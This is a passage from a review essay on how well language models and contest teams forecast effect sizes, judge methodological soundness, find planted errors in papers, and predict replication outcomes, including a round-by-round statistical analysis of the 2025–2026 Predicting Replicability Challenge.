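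One reason may be that the models treat actions as following from beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking climate-friendly action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 among the simulated ones. Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite. The predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally shifted in the direction of the new argument, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern.

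The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of Li and Ji's models and do better in a newer test on economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra, the preregistered plans of studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models forecast the size of each effect directly, without simulating participants. On 862 effects from 21 papers, Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the average effect in the other papers was used as the forecast.

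The forecasts were also much less exaggerated than GPT-4's. For three of the newest models, the slope relating reported effects to forecasts was between 0.86 and 0.90. Forecasts twice the real size would give a slope of about 0.5. The difference in method and subject may explain part of the difference from GPT-4. The models' stated uncertainty was also informative, as their 80% ranges contained the reported effect 75% to 83% of the time, except for GPT-5.1, whose ranges contained it 65% of the time.

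Almost all of Vivalt's studies were randomised experiments, so claims based on observational data remain mostly untested. Authors' choices about what to report still affect the results used to score the forecasts. The plans yielded 14,103 forecasting questions, but most had no clearly matching number in the finished paper. After further checks, 1,459 remained.

Even an accurate forecast of an effect's size can be wrong about whether a replication will succeed. Suppose a replication measures an effect with a standard error of 0.04, so the effect must exceed about 0.08 to be significant. A model forecasts 0.10 and the replication finds 0.05. The forecast is off by slightly less than Astra's median error, but it predicted a success and the replication failed.

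## Rating the soundness of methods from the text of a paper

A soundness rating is a referee's judgment of whether the methods in a finished paper support its claim, whereas a forecast of an effect's size can be made from the study's plan alone. A model that rated soundness well would let a funder screen thousands of papers cheaply. The first attempts with language models went badly. Newer models find a large share of the errors that researchers plant in papers, but it is much less clear that finding such errors helps to predict which claims will replicate.

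### GPT-3.5 and 158 methods sections

*ChatGPT struggles to recognize reproducible science* used a structured prompt to have GPT-3.5 read the methods sections of 158 articles and predict from that text whether each article was reproducible. GPT-3.5 classified 18 articles correctly (11.4%) and 29 incorrectly (18.4%). For the other 111 (70.3%), it had trouble interpreting key details of the methods and gave no usable verdict.

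The 11.4% counts every missing verdict as a mistake, so it isn't an accuracy in the usual sense. GPT-3.5 was right on 38% of the 47 articles it did classify. Guessing by coin flip would score that low or lower in about 7% of such tests, so there is no strong evidence that the model was worse than guessing, and none that it was better.

The labels probably come from earlier work at the same Taiwanese university. *Long sequence transformer encoders for prediction of scientific reproducibility* (Melo Peralta, 2023) also used the methods sections of 158 articles, taken from projects that had tried to repeat published work in psychology, economics and two areas of data analysis. Those projects had judged 67 of the articles reproducible. The large projects of this kind in psychology and economics collected new data, so for articles in those fields "reproducible" mostly means that the finding replicated.

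If the labels are the same, always answering "not reproducible" would have been right for 58% of the articles, and always answering "reproducible" for 42%. GPT-3.5's 38% is close to the second figure, so nearly all of its 47 verdicts may have been "reproducible". This is a guess, but other researchers found that the same model praised bad practice.

The task was also hard for models trained specifically for it. Melo Peralta trained four older language models on the 158 articles and tested them by five-fold cross-validation. The models nearly memorized the training articles, with accuracies of 80 to 100%, but only two beat the 58% baseline on held-out articles, each in just one fold. A methods section may contain too little information about the outcome, or 158 articles may be too few to learn from.

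No one appears to have repeated the test with a newer model. In a later approach, *ARA* (2026), language-model agents turn a paper into a graph of its sources, methods, experiments and end points, rate how well each step could be reconstructed, and combine the ratings into a score. The score mainly reflects how completely the authors described their work. If the write-up of the invented exam study left out what happened to students who arrived late, its score should fall, even though the omission doesn't affect whether plants raise marks.

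### Flawed protocols and p-hacking

In *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024) wrote fictional research protocols containing practices such as p-hacking, then posed as scientists who wanted feedback. This task was easier because the text contained the evidence of each fault.

P-hacking means trying several analyses, or several points at which to stop collecting data, and keeping whichever gives a significant result. Suppose plants have no effect on exam marks. A team that analyses the data once, after 80 students, has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the team looks at the data after 40 students, stops if the p-value is below 0.05 and otherwise continues to 80, the chance rises to about 8%. With five evenly spaced looks, it is about 14%. A team that compares marks in five unrelated subjects and reports only the significant results has a chance of $1 - 0.95^5$,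 or 23%, of at least one false positive. Readers can't tell from the reported p-value alone that the team did any of this.

Three of the protocols had blatant flaws and three had subtle ones. In one blatant case, the researchers said they had stopped at 30 participants per group because the effect was already significant. In the matching subtle case, the researchers mentioned that their results were significant at 50 participants per group, then described collecting 150 for the next study. An experienced reviewer might suspect from the difference that they had stopped the first study because the results had reached significance.

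Each model received every protocol after each of 18 opening prompts, which produced 216 responses. Two coders scored the responses out of 10 without knowing which model or condition each came from.

| Model | Blatant protocols | Subtle protocols |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.86 | 7.26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.39 | 4.05 |

Lehr and colleagues report in their summary that GPT-4 corrected 88.6% of blatant and 72.6% of subtle issues. These percentages are average marks on a checklist, not the share of flawed studies that GPT-4 recognised as flawed. The researchers expanded the checklists over three drafts, from eight points to nine to ten, as they noticed things they had missed. On protocols with blatant flaws, GPT-4 therefore covered about as much as the researchers' own drafts did on average.

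GPT-3.5 often missed the lapses. Several times it complimented the researchers on adding participants after checking for significance, because this "added statistical power".

The wording of the request mattered for the quality of feedback, though not in the way the researchers had planned. Claiming to be a famous professor or a nervous beginner made no reliable difference. Feedback was better when the prompt mentioned research ethics at all (7.35 points against 5.78), and this seemed to hold even when the prompt asked the model to impersonate a data fabricator. A model may therefore be able to detect more problems than it reports when asked vaguely for comments.

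All six protocols were flawed, so a model that reported p-hacking in every protocol would have done well. Lehr and colleagues also wrote two protocols with exemplary methods and asked the models to identify the good practices. GPT-4 found 93% of them and GPT-3.5 found 90%. But this test doesn't measure whether or how often the models would report nonexistent flaws if asked to criticize a sound study.

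A more basic difference is that the protocols describe questionable practices openly, whereas researchers who stopped collecting data at a convenient moment rarely say so in a published paper. GPT-4's marks are good evidence that it knew the rules of sound practice and could apply them to a candid description, but weaker evidence that it could detect questionable practices that a paper left out, perhaps because its authors did not realise they mattered.

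### Risk-of-bias forms and quality scores

A form with set questions can make a soundness rating less vague. Medical reviewers who combine clinical trials have a standard one from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews. It covers five sources of bias in a randomised trial: the assignment of patients to groups, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcomes, the measurement of outcomes, and selective reporting. The reviewer answers the questions about each source and rates the risk as low, high or somewhere between. A language model can fill in the same form, and researchers can compare its ratings with those of human reviewers.

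Raw agreement is misleading here for the same reason that raw accuracy was misleading for replication forecasts. Suppose human reviewers rate 75% of trials as low risk. A model that answers "low" every time agrees with them 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters' answers were unrelated. The constant answer has a kappa of 0. A second model that also rates 75% of trials as low risk, and agrees with the reviewers on 80% of them, has an expected agreement of 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625, and a kappa of 0.47. Human reviewers disagree with each other too, so a kappa of 1 is not a realistic target.

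Much larger tests have used a single overall score. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, score 96,800 articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. The model read only each article's title and abstract, and scored it from one star (nationally relevant) to four (world leading).

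Thelwall's method is to ask for the score several times, up to 30 in some studies, and take the average. If ChatGPT gives an article three stars 25 times and four stars 5 times, the average is 3.17, which suggests that the article is slightly better than one that gets three stars every time. Averaging removes the part of each score that varies from run to run. If a single score has a correlation of $r$ with true quality, and two runs on the same articles correlate with each other at $\rho$, the average of $k$ runs correlates with quality at

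$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}} .$$

With $r = 0.30$ and $\rho = 0.6$, averaging five runs raises the correlation to 0.36, averaging thirty raises it to 0.38, and the limit with infinitely many runs is 0.39. Most of the gain comes from the first few runs, and averaging can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

Thelwall and Yang also tried two ways of getting the same information with fewer runs. The first used the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible scores, which OpenAI's software can report, to calculate a weighted average. For example, if the probabilities are 10% for two stars, 60% for three and 30% for four, the average is 3.2. This method slightly improved the match with human judgements. The second method, asking ChatGPT to write out the percentages itself, made the match substantially worse. That is a reason for caution about prompts that ask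 a model to state the probability that a finding will replicate.

These scores measure soundness only loosely. The assessment defined quality as rigour, originality and significance, and an abstract contains little about rigour. The human benchmark is also indirect, because the assessors destroyed their scores for individual articles. Thelwall and Yang instead compared ChatGPT's score for each article with the submitting department's average. A model could do well on this measure by recognising the topics and writing style of strong departments, even if it could not tell a careful study from a careless one from the same department.

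Peer-review decisions offer a more direct comparison. *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes* (2024) reports correlations between averages of 30 ChatGPT scores and review outcomes. With the full text, the correlation was 0.46 for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but only 0.09 for the journal platform F1000Research. With only titles and abstracts, the F1000Research correlation was 0.00. F1000Research asks referees mainly whether the work is scientifically sound, while ICLR also selects for novelty and importance. The correlation was weaker for the outcome closer to soundness, though the two venues differ in many other ways.

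A quality score should easily catch retracted articles, at least if the model has information about the retraction. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* Most of the retracted or discredited articles received high scores, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. In a separate test, 21 chatbots identified, on average, fewer than half of the retracted papers they were given, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

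One possible explanation, suggested by *What do LLMs know about journal articles*, is that models may not connect criticism they have read online with the article it concerns, and so judge the article by its text, where fabricated data can look sound. If this explanation is right, a model that scores a fraudulent article highly has failed to recall or find the criticism, which is little evidence of whether it can judge methods. Still, an article with a high score may have been discredited.

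### Finding errors in whole papers

Researchers also test models by giving them whole papers with known errors and counting how many they find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers, and Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted them in astrophysics and machine learning papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, covered eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used papers they had helped to write. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used real errors that had led to corrections or retractions.

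| Test | Papers | Errors | Best share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 100 planted | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 177 planted | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 180 planted | 81% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Up to 74 in eight fields | Planted | 72% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 5 in AI | 90 planted | 60% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 26 in mathematics and computing | 29 real | 90% |

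The similar percentages are partly a coincidence, because each team chose how hard its errors would be to find. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, so he had to write subtler ones.

Litvak's test comes closest to a soundness rating. The 100 planted errors in his test came from a list of 62 types, including faulty statistics, measures that don't capture what they are meant to, and unjustified causal conclusions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, and the weakest system, a commercial review tool, found 30. A language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions by hand, so differences of a few errors between systems mean little.

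Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful referee would ask whether other measures had come out differently, but none of the systems raised this question. P-hacking leaves the same kind of gap in a published paper, so GPT-4's success with Lehr and colleagues' candid protocols may not carry over to the cases that matter most for replication.

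Most of the errors Zubeldia and colleagues studied are instead inconsistencies that a reader can locate and verify, at three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might be a figure whose second decimal place differs between the abstract and the main text, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. More severe errors were generally detected more often. In the exam study, a model that can detect such inconsistencies could notice that the abstract reports a gap of 4 points and a table reports 5, but it might still overlook that one group sat the exam in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

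The share of errors found depended heavily on the model and the prompt. GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when asked in one sentence for a referee's report, while Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions of nearly a thousand lines raised Claude's rate to 53% and Gemini's to 37%, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports the same pattern for Pixtral-Large, an older and weaker model. Its detection rate was 14% with one way of presenting the paper and 18% with another, and rose to 25% with both when the prompt told it to verify the content. A model's failure to mention an error in an ordinary review is therefore weak evidence that it could not have found the error.

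Tools help models find errors that are hard to detect from a paper's text alone. In astrophysics, Claude found 91% of the numerical errors when it could write and run checks, compared with 79% when it had the same instructions but no tools. Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, retrieves and reads the cited papers. It found 47% of the misrepresented citations in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned the literature.

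### False alarms and the cost of reading them

A system can raise its detection rate by making more comments. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in Litvak's ten papers but made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check the remaining comments, some of which may be right because the original papers had flaws of their own. All the systems together caught 93 errors, but someone would have to read the 3,641 comments from the 11 systems in his ranking, many of which are presumably duplicates.

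Jayaram and colleagues give an example of the same problem. If each run of a model proposes 10 issues and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, ten runs leave a human with about 100 proposals. If the runs are independent, the chance that those proposals include the critical issue is still only $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

Two of the tests measured false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues gave each system an unaltered copy of every paper and checked the clear-cut problems it reported. False-positive rates were below 10% for most systems, and supposed mathematical errors were the main source. Models and automatic checks made most of these judgements, and a person checked the procedure on one paper. Bianchi and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5 in which a second run of the model reviews the first run's findings and discards the doubtful ones. It reported 316 mistakes in 60 published AI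 papers. The researchers reviewed these themselves and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. They were judging their own system and knew that it had flagged each item, so the true precision may be somewhat lower.

That level of precision makes the checker useful to an author before submission, but the checker is less useful for ranking papers by soundness. It reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published papers, so the presence of a mistake barely distinguishes one paper from another. Human judges considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a reader. Bianchi and colleagues had also told the checker to ignore the choice of experimental design, which matters most when rating soundness in psychology or medicine.

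### What different answer keys can establish

Planted errors give the clearest measure of detection because the researcher knows where each one is. The researcher can also measure the false-alarm rate by testing the system on unaltered copies. Neither figure applies directly to natural errors. Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers, so a system that finds 71% of the errors in a set with equal numbers of each type could find a much larger or smaller share of the errors researchers actually make.

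Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's Paper Assistant Tool on 29 real errors from SPOT, a collection of papers with verified mistakes. The tool divides a paper into sections, examines the difficult ones at greater length and merges the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors in a single pass, and the tool, running on the same model, found 26. This improvement is a fairer measure of what the tool adds than a comparison with the best result in SPOT's original test, 21.1%, because much of the full collection consists of other kinds of errors, such as duplicated figures, and the original grading was stricter.

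These errors had already led to corrections or retractions, so a model might have read about them in training, or the tool could have found them by searching the web. In at least one case, though, it constructed a counterexample that disproved the paper's main theorem, which took more than remembering or looking up an answer. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* uses papers that their authors withdrew from a preprint server, which carries a similar risk. Any such collection contains only errors that somebody has already noticed, so it can't be used to measure how well a model finds errors nobody has noticed.

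Authors' reactions also provide evidence about natural errors. Google offered the tool to authors before two computer-science conferences in 2026, and the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Of the 733 authors who answered the survey for the machine-learning conference, 35% said the tool had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Of the 124 respondents for the theory conference, 12% said the same. Only 65% of the machine-learning respondents and 56% of the theory respondents described the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. Authors returned fewer than one survey for every five papers reviewed, and those the tool had helped may have been more likely to respond.

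A model that agrees with human raters can replace them, which may be enough for a team that has to fill in hundreds of risk-of-bias forms. But if the raters share a mistaken belief, for instance that a famous laboratory's methods are sound, a model that repeats the mistake will get a higher agreement score. The SCORE algorithms trained on expert opinion had this weakness.

Of these answer keys, only the outcomes of repeated studies bear directly on replication, and the 158-article study seems to be the only test here that used them. They are still an imperfect measure of soundness, because a flawed study can replicate and a well-designed one can fail to. Reproducibility is easier to check because a model can rerun the analysis, as Holtdirk and colleagues had models do, instead of predicting the result from the text.

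Using soundness ratings as forecasts assumes that failures to replicate come largely from practices such as p-hacking and selective reporting, that these practices leave traces in the text, and that a model can learn to detect them. *Interpretable Research Replication Prediction via Variational Contextual Consistency Sentence Masking* (2022) states this assumption explicitly. Some traces are easy to detect. P-hacking tends to leave p-values just below 0.05, and original p-values do predict replication. The omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test suggest that other traces are much harder to find.

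Among people who forecast whether claims from COVID-19 preprints would replicate, those who scored higher on a quiz about statistics and research practice were no more accurate, though 29 replications could have revealed only a large advantage.

Even a perfect detector of flaws might be a mediocre forecaster of replication. Suppose that half of a set of claims replicate, and that serious, visible flaws occur in 60% of the studies that fail and 40% of those that replicate. A perfect detector that predicted failure for every flawed study would have an AUC of 0.60. A detector with today's detection rates, which finds 71% of the flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the clean studies, would have an AUC of 0.56. In this invented example, perfect detection would add only 0.04, and a stronger link between flaws and failure would help more than a better detector. To measure that link, researchers would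 need to collect soundness ratings of claims whose replications are still unpublished, then check whether the ratings add anything to the original p-values.

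## The Predicting Replicability Challenge, 2025–2026

The Predicting Replicability Challenge was a public contest to predict the results of unpublished replications. While the outcomes were still hidden, teams submitted a probability that each claim would replicate, and the organisers scored the probabilities afterwards. The Center for Open Science planned the contest as an extension of SCORE, whose algorithms had failed to distinguish replicable claims from non-replicable ones. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, funded it.

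### The task

For each claim, teams received details of the article, the text of the result chosen for replication and, where available, its effect size and p-value. One sample claim from the Center for Open Science comes from a study of time pressure, which found that people who saw more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time. The organisers listed the effect size as a Cohen's f² of 0.11, which is the variation that the groups explain divided by the variation they leave unexplained (here roughly 10% by 90%). They listed the p-value as 0.006, although the claim text gives it only as below 0.05. This is just above the 0.005 cut-off in the p-value rule that matched the earlier prediction markets, so the rule would predict that the replication fails.

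Other rows were less complete. One sample claim links higher unemployment and slower economic growth to more negative framing of the European Union. Its text covers several results, including one that was not significant. The organisers had no effect size for the claim and could list its p-value only as below 0.001. A careful team could have calculated a more precise p-value from the test statistic in the text.

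Teams could also read the papers. Under the contest rules, the Center for Open Science supplied any paper that a team could not easily get, if the team used it only to develop its method. For training, teams had the curated set of 300 replication outcomes, with more added during the year. The outcomes came from a crowdsourced database run by FORRT, a group that promotes open and reproducible research. FORRT recruited paid curators to extend and check the database.

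Each team could enter up to three sets of scores per round, and its best set counted for the prizes. Nobody could join two teams, which would have given them extra attempts. First prize was $15,000 in the second round and $7,500 in the third.

### Round 1: worse than answering 0.5

Ten teams entered the first round in October 2025. They submitted 30 sets of scores, the maximum allowed, for 132 claims whose replications SCORE had run but not yet published. The organisers compared each team's best set with two baselines. One was a constant 0.5, which always has a Brier score of 0.25. The other was a random number between 0 and 1 for each claim, which has an expected Brier score of 1/3 whatever the outcomes.

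In this round, every team's predictions scored better than random numbers but worse than a constant prediction of 0.5 for all 132 claims.

According to the Center for Open Science's preprint on the first two rounds, the median AUC was 0.53 and the median accuracy was 51%. Answering "will replicate" every time would have been right for 52% of the claims. The 20% of claims that the teams rated most likely to replicate did so only four percentage points more often than the 20% they rated least likely.

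Weak ranking does not by itself push a Brier score above 0.25, since a forecaster with no information can stay close to 0.5. The teams' forecasts were also too confident. If $\bar p$ is the average forecast, $s$ the standard deviation of the forecasts, $r$ their correlation with the outcomes and $\bar f$ the base rate, then

$$B = \bar f(1-\bar f) + (\bar p-\bar f)^2 + s^2 - 2rs\sqrt{\bar f(1-\bar f)} .$$

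The first term is the uncertainty in the test set, and the second is the penalty for misjudging the overall replication rate. The last two are the penalty and the benefit of giving different claims different probabilities. When about half of the claims replicate, the last term is close to $rs$, so spreading the forecasts out improves the score only if $s$ is smaller than $r$.

An AUC of 0.53 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05. Suppose a team with that correlation gives half of the claims 0.7 and the other half 0.3. Placing each forecast 0.2 away from 0.5 adds 0.04 to the Brier score, and the correlation subtracts only 0.01. The score is then about 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 for every claim. Moving every forecast most of the way back to 0.5 would remove the loss, but even the ideal spread would improve on 0.25 by less than 0.001. Better calibration could have prevented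 these teams' poor scores, but it would not have made their forecasts useful.

### Round 2: a real improvement, on different claims

The second round closed on January 7, 2026. The organisers released the outcomes of Round 1 as extra training data and gave teams 130 new claims to assess, also from SCORE. Eight teams returned and seven joined. The Center for Open Science reports that every team's best entry beat 0.25 this time. The median AUC rose to 0.66, and the median accuracy rose to 63%, compared with a base rate of 55%.

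The gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated fifths of claims was much wider. About 78% of claims in the top fifth replicated, compared with about 33% in the bottom fifth.

Calibration improved too. In Round 1, claims replicated about half the time regardless of their forecast. In Round 2, the replication rate rose with the forecast, but the most extreme forecasts were still too extreme: claims with forecasts below 0.3 replicated more often than predicted, and claims with forecasts above 0.9 less often. Most forecasts for successes and failures still overlapped. Forecasts centred near 0.6 for claims that replicated and stayed around 0.5 for claims that failed.

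Less confident forecasts alone can't explain the improvement. Pulling every forecast towards 0.5 keeps the claims in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUC or which claims are in the top fifth. Either the teams had become better at ranking claims or the new claims were easier to rank.

The organisers think a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the base rates were similar in the two rounds. But two sets of claims with the same base rate can still differ in difficulty, for example if one contains many obvious cases, such as large studies with tiny p-values, and the other contains mostly borderline ones. With the approximation used earlier for SCORE's human forecasters, the 95% interval for a team with the median AUC is about 0.43 to 0.63 in Round 1 and 0.57 to 0.75 in Round 2. So the median Round 2 team was very probably better than guessing, but some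 of the improvement since Round 1 could come from the choice of claims. Running the Round 1 methods unchanged on the Round 2 claims would show how much of it does.

The 0.25 baseline had also become slightly easier to beat, because teams now knew the base rate from Round 1. A team that gave every Round 2 claim that probability, 0.52, would have scored about 0.248. The fact that every team beat the baseline is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the AUC or the gap between 78% and 33%.

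That gap would be useful to a funder who has money for a few replications and wants to re-test doubtful claims. If the funder picks from the bottom fifth, two-thirds of the claims will fail, compared with 45% of claims picked at random. The same forecast is much less helpful for judging a single paper, because a third of the claims in the bottom fifth held up.

According to the organisers' preprint, the top models matched or beat earlier efforts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. The median team's AUC of 0.66 is lower than the 0.76 of SCORE's two human teams, but the human figure comes from 37 replications and the difference is well within the margin of error.

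### The target of 0.20

After Round 2, the organisers set a harder test, writing that models would need to score below 0.20 consistently for automated prediction to be a workable solution to the problem of evaluating research. They noted that scientific publishing had grown from just under 4 million publications in 2000 to more than 10 million in 2024, while the pool of reviewers had not kept pace. AI-written research adds to reviewers' workload.

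The target is a 20% improvement on the naive baseline, since $1 - 0.20/0.25 = 0.2$. The organisers do not derive it from the consequences of wrong forecasts for any particular use, but we can work out how much skill is needed to reach it. When half of the claims replicate, the formula above reduces to about $0.25 - r^2/4$ for a forecaster with the right average and the ideal spread. If forecasts are also roughly bell-shaped, each AUC corresponds to a correlation and a best possible Brier score.

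| Forecasters | Median AUC | Correlation with outcomes | Best possible Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge teams, Round 1 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.249 |
| Challenge teams, Round 2 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.230 |
| SCORE's human teams | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.200 |

The last column shows the score that the ranking skill would give with perfect calibration, so typical forecasters' actual scores would be higher. By this estimate, the median Round 2 team could not have reached 0.20 just by adjusting its probabilities. It would have needed to rank claims roughly as well as SCORE's human forecasters and be almost perfectly calibrated.

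Older results also suggest the target is hard to meet. On the 70 earlier replications that Vu and Faridani used, neither the prediction markets nor their own statistical model scored below 0.20 overall. The model did so only in economics (0.188) and the markets only in social science (0.190). Both scored 0.243 in psychology. The Challenge uses different claims, so the comparison is rough.

A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.20 would still make many mistakes. For example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could get that score by giving half the claims a 0.72 chance of replicating and the other half a 0.28 chance. More than a quarter of the claims in the first half would then fail to replicate. Adam Russell, who conceived SCORE at DARPA, told The New York Times that he had hoped for a kind of credit score that would tell people whether they could base a policy on a finding. Forecasts with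 a Brier score of 0.20 would be good enough for that only if a policymaker can accept being wrong about one finding in four.

### Round 3: health claims and a lower base rate

SCORE was publishing its results by the time the final round opened on April 22, 2026, so its outcomes could no longer serve as a hidden test. The organisers instead took the new claims from the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. Fifteen teams took part, six of them for the first time. They submitted forecasts for 46 claims, and the organisers scored the 41 whose replications were complete.

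The Center for Open Science reported in August 2026 that only 8 of the 15 teams beat a score of 0.25. The median score was better than in Round 1, but scores varied widely and several were relatively high. The teams were better at ranking the claims than at assigning them probabilities. Of the claims ranked in the top fifth, 61% replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. This gap of 32 points was down from 45 in Round 2. The teams' clearest fault was overconfidence about success, as the claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than predicted.

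One possible cause is the drop in the base rate, from 52% and 55% in the first two rounds to 46% in Round 3. The teams had the earlier outcomes to learn from, and the organisers suggest that forecasts may have been anchored to a rate about 10 points too high.

Anchoring alone would have worsened a team's score only slightly. In the formula, an average forecast of 0.55 with a base rate of 0.46 adds 0.09², or about 0.008, to the score. A team with the Round 2 median correlation of 0.28 and the ideal spread would go from 0.23 to about 0.24, still better than the baseline. An overconfident team with the same correlation but twice the ideal spread would gain nothing from telling claims apart. It would score about 0.249 with the right base rate and 0.257 with the wrong one. Several of the teams that failed to beat 0.25 may have ranked the claims usefully but scaled their probabilities badly.

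The lower base rate also reversed the small advantage that a constant answer had in Round 2. A team that always answered 0.54, the combined base rate of the first two rounds, would have scored 0.255 and failed to beat the baseline.

The change in the source of the claims may matter more. In Round 1, teams had trained on older replication projects and were tested on SCORE claims, and almost nothing they had learned carried over. Before Round 2 they could train on SCORE outcomes, and they did well on further SCORE claims. In Round 3 the test claims came from a new source again, and the results fell between those of the first two rounds. Critics of the text classifier that scored 14,000 psychology papers had warned about this kind of shift. The three rounds aren't proof that the shift caused the differences, because the teams, the claims and probably the underlying models also changed. But results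 for papers from a new field are likely to be closer to those of Round 3 than Round 2.

Chance is another explanation. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each claim a probability of either 0.64 or 0.36 has an expected Brier score of 0.23. She would score worse than 0.25 about 6% of the time on 130 claims, but almost one time in five on 41 claims. All 15 teams also forecast the same 41 claims, so a few surprising outcomes could have worsened many teams' scores at once.

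The gap between 61% and 29% is just as uncertain. The top and bottom fifths of 41 claims contain about eight claims each, so for a single team the margin of error on the difference is more than 40 percentage points. Pooling 15 teams reduces this margin only to the extent that they put different claims at the top and bottom.

### Best entries and unknown methods

In its reports on the individual rounds, the Center compares teams by their best entries, chosen after the outcomes were known. That is a fair way to award a prize, but a funder must choose a method before the outcomes are known.

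The size of the resulting bias depends on how similar a team's three entries were. If they had equal skill and independent luck, the best of the three would look better than it was by about 0.018 on 41 claims and 0.010 on 130. Entries from one team forecast the same claims, usually with related methods, so the true figures are probably smaller. Even with this bias, no team scored below 0.25 in Round 1. In Round 2 the bias probably barely affected the main result, since the preprint reports that nearly all of the models, not just each team's best, beat the baseline. It matters most in Round 3, where the test set was smallest and about half of the teams failed to beat the baseline even with their best entry.

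A bigger limitation for anyone interested in language models is that the Center for Open Science's results do not separate teams by method. Teams could use any automated method, and the Center mentioned language models, agents built on them and other kinds of machine learning as possibilities. Its accounts of the rounds include medians and the number of teams above and below the baseline, but not the winners' scores.

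A team could have entered the contest by prompting a language model for probabilities or by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its internal weights, on the few hundred training outcomes. It could also have used an agent to read the whole paper in steps, recalculate a p-value from the reported test statistic and compare the sample size with those of similar studies. With any of these approaches, a small statistical model could then have rescaled the answers to match past replication rates.

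These designs would have different weaknesses. A prompted model needs no training examples, so a change of source might affect it less, but its stated probabilities may be badly calibrated. Rescaling them on SCORE outcomes would help in Round 2 and could hurt in Round 3, because it builds in SCORE's base rate. A team could also have ignored the text and fitted a curve to the p-values. A model of that kind scored 0.216 on the older replications, so a good score in the Challenge is not by itself evidence that a language model understood anything about a study. Beating the organisers' two baselines, a constant and random numbers, would not show this either.

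AI companies released stronger models between October 2025 and June 2026, and some teams may have switched to them. If they did, the stronger models did not prevent the drop in Round 3, but without a list of the teams' methods, nobody can tell whether they made the drop smaller.

The rules require teams to publish all their scores and a detailed description of their methods once the contest ends, but teams may keep their models private. In August 2026 the organisers promised a fuller analysis that autumn, including a comparison with SCORE's algorithms. It does not appear to have come out by early December.

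A separate project should provide more direct evidence about language models. The Center for Open Science's *From Open Science to AI* describes benchmarks that the Center is building with three American universities and funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The project will test how well systems based on language models evaluate, replicate and conduct research, and will compare their judgements with those of people. The Challenge had no human entrants, so its rounds cannot show whether a researcher given the same claims and statistics would have done better.

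## What the forecasts rest on: memory, base rates and reported statistics

Very few experiments have tested both language models and people on predicting whether the same findings would replicate. A model can score well without judging the study if the outcome was in its training data or its estimate of the base rate is accurate. Even when it does use the paper, it may rely on little beyond the p-value.

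The human figure used for comparison with the simulated participants comes from *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (2019), in which Forsell and colleagues ran prediction markets on 24 of that project's studies.

| Forecaster and task | Items | Base rate | Score | Constant answer | People | Outcomes public before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Altmejd and colleagues | 131 | 43% | 70% right | 57% right | 65.5% right on 55 of the same studies | Yes, but held out |
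| Text and metadata, Herzenstein and colleagues | 299 | 42% | AUC 0.725 | 0.5 | None | Yes, but held out |
| Model of p-values, Vu and Faridani | 70 | Not reported | Brier 0.216 | 0.25 | 0.220 on the same studies | Yes, but not used |
| GPT-3.5 reading methods sections | 47 of 158 | Probably 42% | 38% right | 58% right | None | Probably |
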